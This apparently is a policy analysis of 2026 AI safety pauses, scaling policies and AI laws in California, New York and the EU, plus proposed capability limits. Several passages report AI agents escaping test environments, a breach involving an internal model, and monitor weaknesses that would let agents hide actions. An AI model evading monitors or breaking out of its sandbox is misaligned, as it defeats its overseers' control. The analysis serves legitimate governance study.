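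The evidence for restarting was less complete than an outsider might want. In its statement in The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that take some skill to exploit, or that a model could use before anyone reacts. On October 22, three weeks after the restart, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organizations hadn't verified this.

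Eleven days is short for work on this scale, though OpenAI may have needed no more because it had been rebuilding its research systems since July. But OpenAI set the conditions for the restart itself and judged whether it had met them, and training could not resume until it decided that it had. Agreeing to let METR check the repairs first might have delayed the restart by a week or two.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra

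OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI cites it as an example of a model that it withholds when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The older GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement to an existing product.

OpenAI continued to release other models in the meantime. In late October, less than two months after it first rated a model Critical, it launched a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for developers and all users on its paid Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. Terra operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it costs half as much as its predecessor and keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra.

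That isn't necessarily reckless, because scaling policies are meant to allow dangerous capabilities once suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI also found Terra more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of its task. But a low price makes large-scale misuse cheaper if the safeguards fail.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January without an incident prompting the delay. Mathur reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

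Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. But only pre-training stopped, so Anthropic could continue to improve and sell the models it already had.

The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a newly listed stock, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it makes it harder to argue that they would severely punish a company for waiting six weeks.

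### Which steps the policies required

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's current policy is much less definite. The two policies required very little of what the companies did in the events of 2026.

| Step | Relevant rule | Required or discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops Astra work that doesn't meet new controls, early August | Halt for Critical models | Discretionary, because OpenAI hadn't yet rated Astra Critical |
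| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and holds its largest run, August | None that clearly applies | Discretionary |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 20 | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Arguably required for models at that level, though OpenAI chose the scope and length |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release | Unclear, because OpenAI hasn't published the standard that it missed |
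| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | None that the company cites | Discretionary |

OpenAI's halt rule is weaker than it appears because the company can end a halt by specifying a standard that it doesn't have to publish. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and said that it needed stronger safeguards. The rule could then have caused a long, visible stop, but OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It had presumably settled on the safeguards during August, before the rule applied. That would be a sensible order, but it leaves outsiders nothing to check.

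Anthropic's delay is an odder case. Under version 2.2 of its scaling policy, its November declaration about accelerated research would have required it to have security against state attackers, or to accept restrictions until it did. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February, then nine months later chose to delay training, partly to improve its weight security. Critics can say the old rule was right, and Anthropic can answer that it acted responsibly without one. But the old rule's restrictions would have lasted until security was good enough, whereas Anthropic can end a voluntary delay at any time.

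Two good decisions by two companies in one autumn are also limited evidence of how those companies will act under more pressure. OpenAI says that its September pause had "a real competitive cost," but none of these pauses lasted long enough for a rival to overtake the company that paused.

### What the law adds

A legal duty is useful because a company can't drop it when it becomes expensive. Most of the American laws require a developer to publish its rules and follow them, but they don't set a minimum strength for its safeguards.

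California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks, and protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and their own staff. A developer must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can adopt a weak framework, or weaken a strong one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have let Anthropic replace version 2 of its scaling policy with version 3.

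A company can also keep some promises out of the legal document. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for Senate Bill 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will give the government one text and use another for their real decisions. The reason may be innocent, since lawyers prefer precise commitments and a safety policy has to discuss uncertain plans. To find out whether a particular promise is enforceable, a reader has to check which document contains it.

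New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its history shows the difference between the two kinds of duty. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The negotiated version dropped this clause and came close to California's law, though it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of the usual 15 days. The dropped clause was vague, but it addressed the danger itself, so a company could have violated it even while fully following its own framework.

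Illinois has added an audit requirement. An outside auditor can discover that a company skipped a promised test, which neither the public nor a state official would easily notice. But if the auditor checks a company only against its own framework, a company that promises little can get a perfect report. An audit would reveal more if the law also stated what the safeguards must achieve.

European law comes closest to that. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market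 or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet the European duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to set criteria in advance for which risks they would accept, and to proceed only if a model meets them. If it doesn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. This is the closest current law comes to the original promise to stop. A signatory must also name the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders. Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes the insiders with the best access, so the European regulator could reasonably ask how the company protects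 against them.

The code still leaves the company to define acceptable risk, and "adequate" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimize." But while OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the Preparedness Framework, the Commission can now disagree with it about whether it has met the AI Act. The effect of this depends on whether the Commission has enough technical staff to challenge a developer's risk assessment and is willing to do so.

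### How OpenAI maps its policy to the law

The May 2026 document that fits OpenAI's practices to Californian and European law is called the Frontier Governance Framework. It rests on the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI did not build a second safety system for regulators. Much of what California asks for was already there:

| What Senate Bill 53 asks a developer to describe | Where the Preparedness Framework deals with it |
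|---|---|
| Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | High and Critical |
| How it reduces risks and reviews whether its measures are adequate | Safeguards Report, reviewed by the Safety Advisory Group |
| How it protects unreleased weights | List of security controls for High models |
| Who makes sure that staff follow the process | Safety Advisory Group and company leadership |
| How it manages catastrophic risk from internal use | Mainly the rule that Critical models need safeguards during development |

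The fit is poorest in the last row, where California asks about internal use of any frontier model but OpenAI's rule didn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the High model that took part in the Hugging Face breach. Taking a legal question about internal risk seriously might have led OpenAI to ask sooner what would happen if it ran such a model without its usual protections.

The mapping also shows how a policy's vagueness carries over into law. OpenAI can truthfully tell California that it reviews whether its safeguards sufficiently minimize severe harm. The state can check that the review took place, but it would struggle to show that the review's conclusion was wrong.

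### California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safeguards

California used much older law when it did challenge the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face breach, claiming that inadequate security and monitoring during tests had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping their test environment before the attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

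OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has investigated the problem openly and strengthened its safeguards. The first claim resembles the competition argument. Other companies' having the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were good enough, though it may help a court judge what a careful company would have done at the time.

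If the case succeeds, a court could impose safeguards that no policy or AI law requires. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, take years, and require a judge to settle technical questions that engineers dispute. Fines and damages also can't deter a company from risking harm that would cost more than everything it owns, since it can't pay more than that.

Thezvi quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that liability alone wouldn't ensure safety. Regulation and liability complement each other well, because regulation can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt, while the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to go further when it knows of a danger the regulator has missed.

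### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make much of this mandatory before training begins. It would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the general pace of development. The last part would bar companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. This is the original idea of a scaling policy, except that the government would decide whether the safeguards are good enough. He wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

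The most specific proposal would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model with significantly greater capabilities could help develop better models. This would give staff time to study the model before it began work in which sabotage is especially hard to notice. Mathur reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security research once the model is cleared for internal use.

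If a developer developed a new frontier model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave 30 days in which the newest model could speed up research, and a 60-day wait would leave 60. Anthropic's 14-day wait would leave 106 days, or 88% of the cycle. Two weeks may be enough to run a set of tests but would hardly slow research. Anthropic says it could lengthen the period later.

Thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would bind a reluctant company. The major laboratories already test their models, and a developer could fill a mandatory risk report with text that satisfies the law without revealing much. He asks who would audit the reports and who would decide that one was inadequate. Amodei does propose letting regulators block a model, which would give an audit consequences. But unless the rules state how strong safeguards must be, the regulator would have to decide that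 itself, as companies have struggled to do, while a company waited to train a model worth billions.

### OpenAI's proposals and the use of perplexity

In a post at the end of November, OpenAI proposed that there should be limits, revised over time, on how much smarter AI becomes than people, and that developers should pass each successive capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The company wants such standards to apply across the industry so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage. Unlike Amodei's essay, the post doesn't name anyone who would enforce them. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* does call for governments to impose security requirements on developers and on the companies that host models, sell services built on them, or use them. Covering the hosts would be valuable because an attacker could steal the weights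 by breaching the least secure data center that holds a copy.

OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for it as a way to compare developers and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, uses the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

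A lower value means better predictions. The figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* convert to a typical probability for the correct token if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively step by step |
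| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

The measure is appealing because a developer can calculate it during pre-training, before the model has learned to use tools or been tested for dangerous skills. Pachocki proposes that developers agree to limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. He expects the need to become urgent because AI-assisted research could produce many advances in pre-training as early as 2027.

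Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the publication but objects that perplexity measures only pre-training, while much recent progress came from later stages. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older and far less capable. A rule based on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally dangerous.

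The other problem is that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. If two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91, the model whose software splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.91, and the one whose software splits it into 80 scores 1.14. The second model then appears to be well short of a limit that the first is about to reach. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the developers would still have to agree on test texts that none of them had used in training.

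Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator therefore can't use perplexity to determine how strong the safeguards need to be. The measure could still work as a signal to stop and test, if each limit came with a list of what a developer must show before continuing. OpenAI wants the list for the first limit to focus on monitoring, but it hasn't proposed a pass mark.

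### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the one shared agreement that American developers have already accepted. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed it in September 2026. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. OpenAI cites it as a reason for letting outside assessors examine its safety controls, according to ITPro, so it has had some effect on at least one company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes it as an agreement to set standards and best practices, and wants Perplexity to be part of that discussion, thezvi reports. The signatories could use it to settle a first limit and the evidence required to pass it without waiting for Congress. If one of them then trained past the limit, the others could object publicly, but their own policies might also let them treat the breach as grounds for lowering their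 safeguards.
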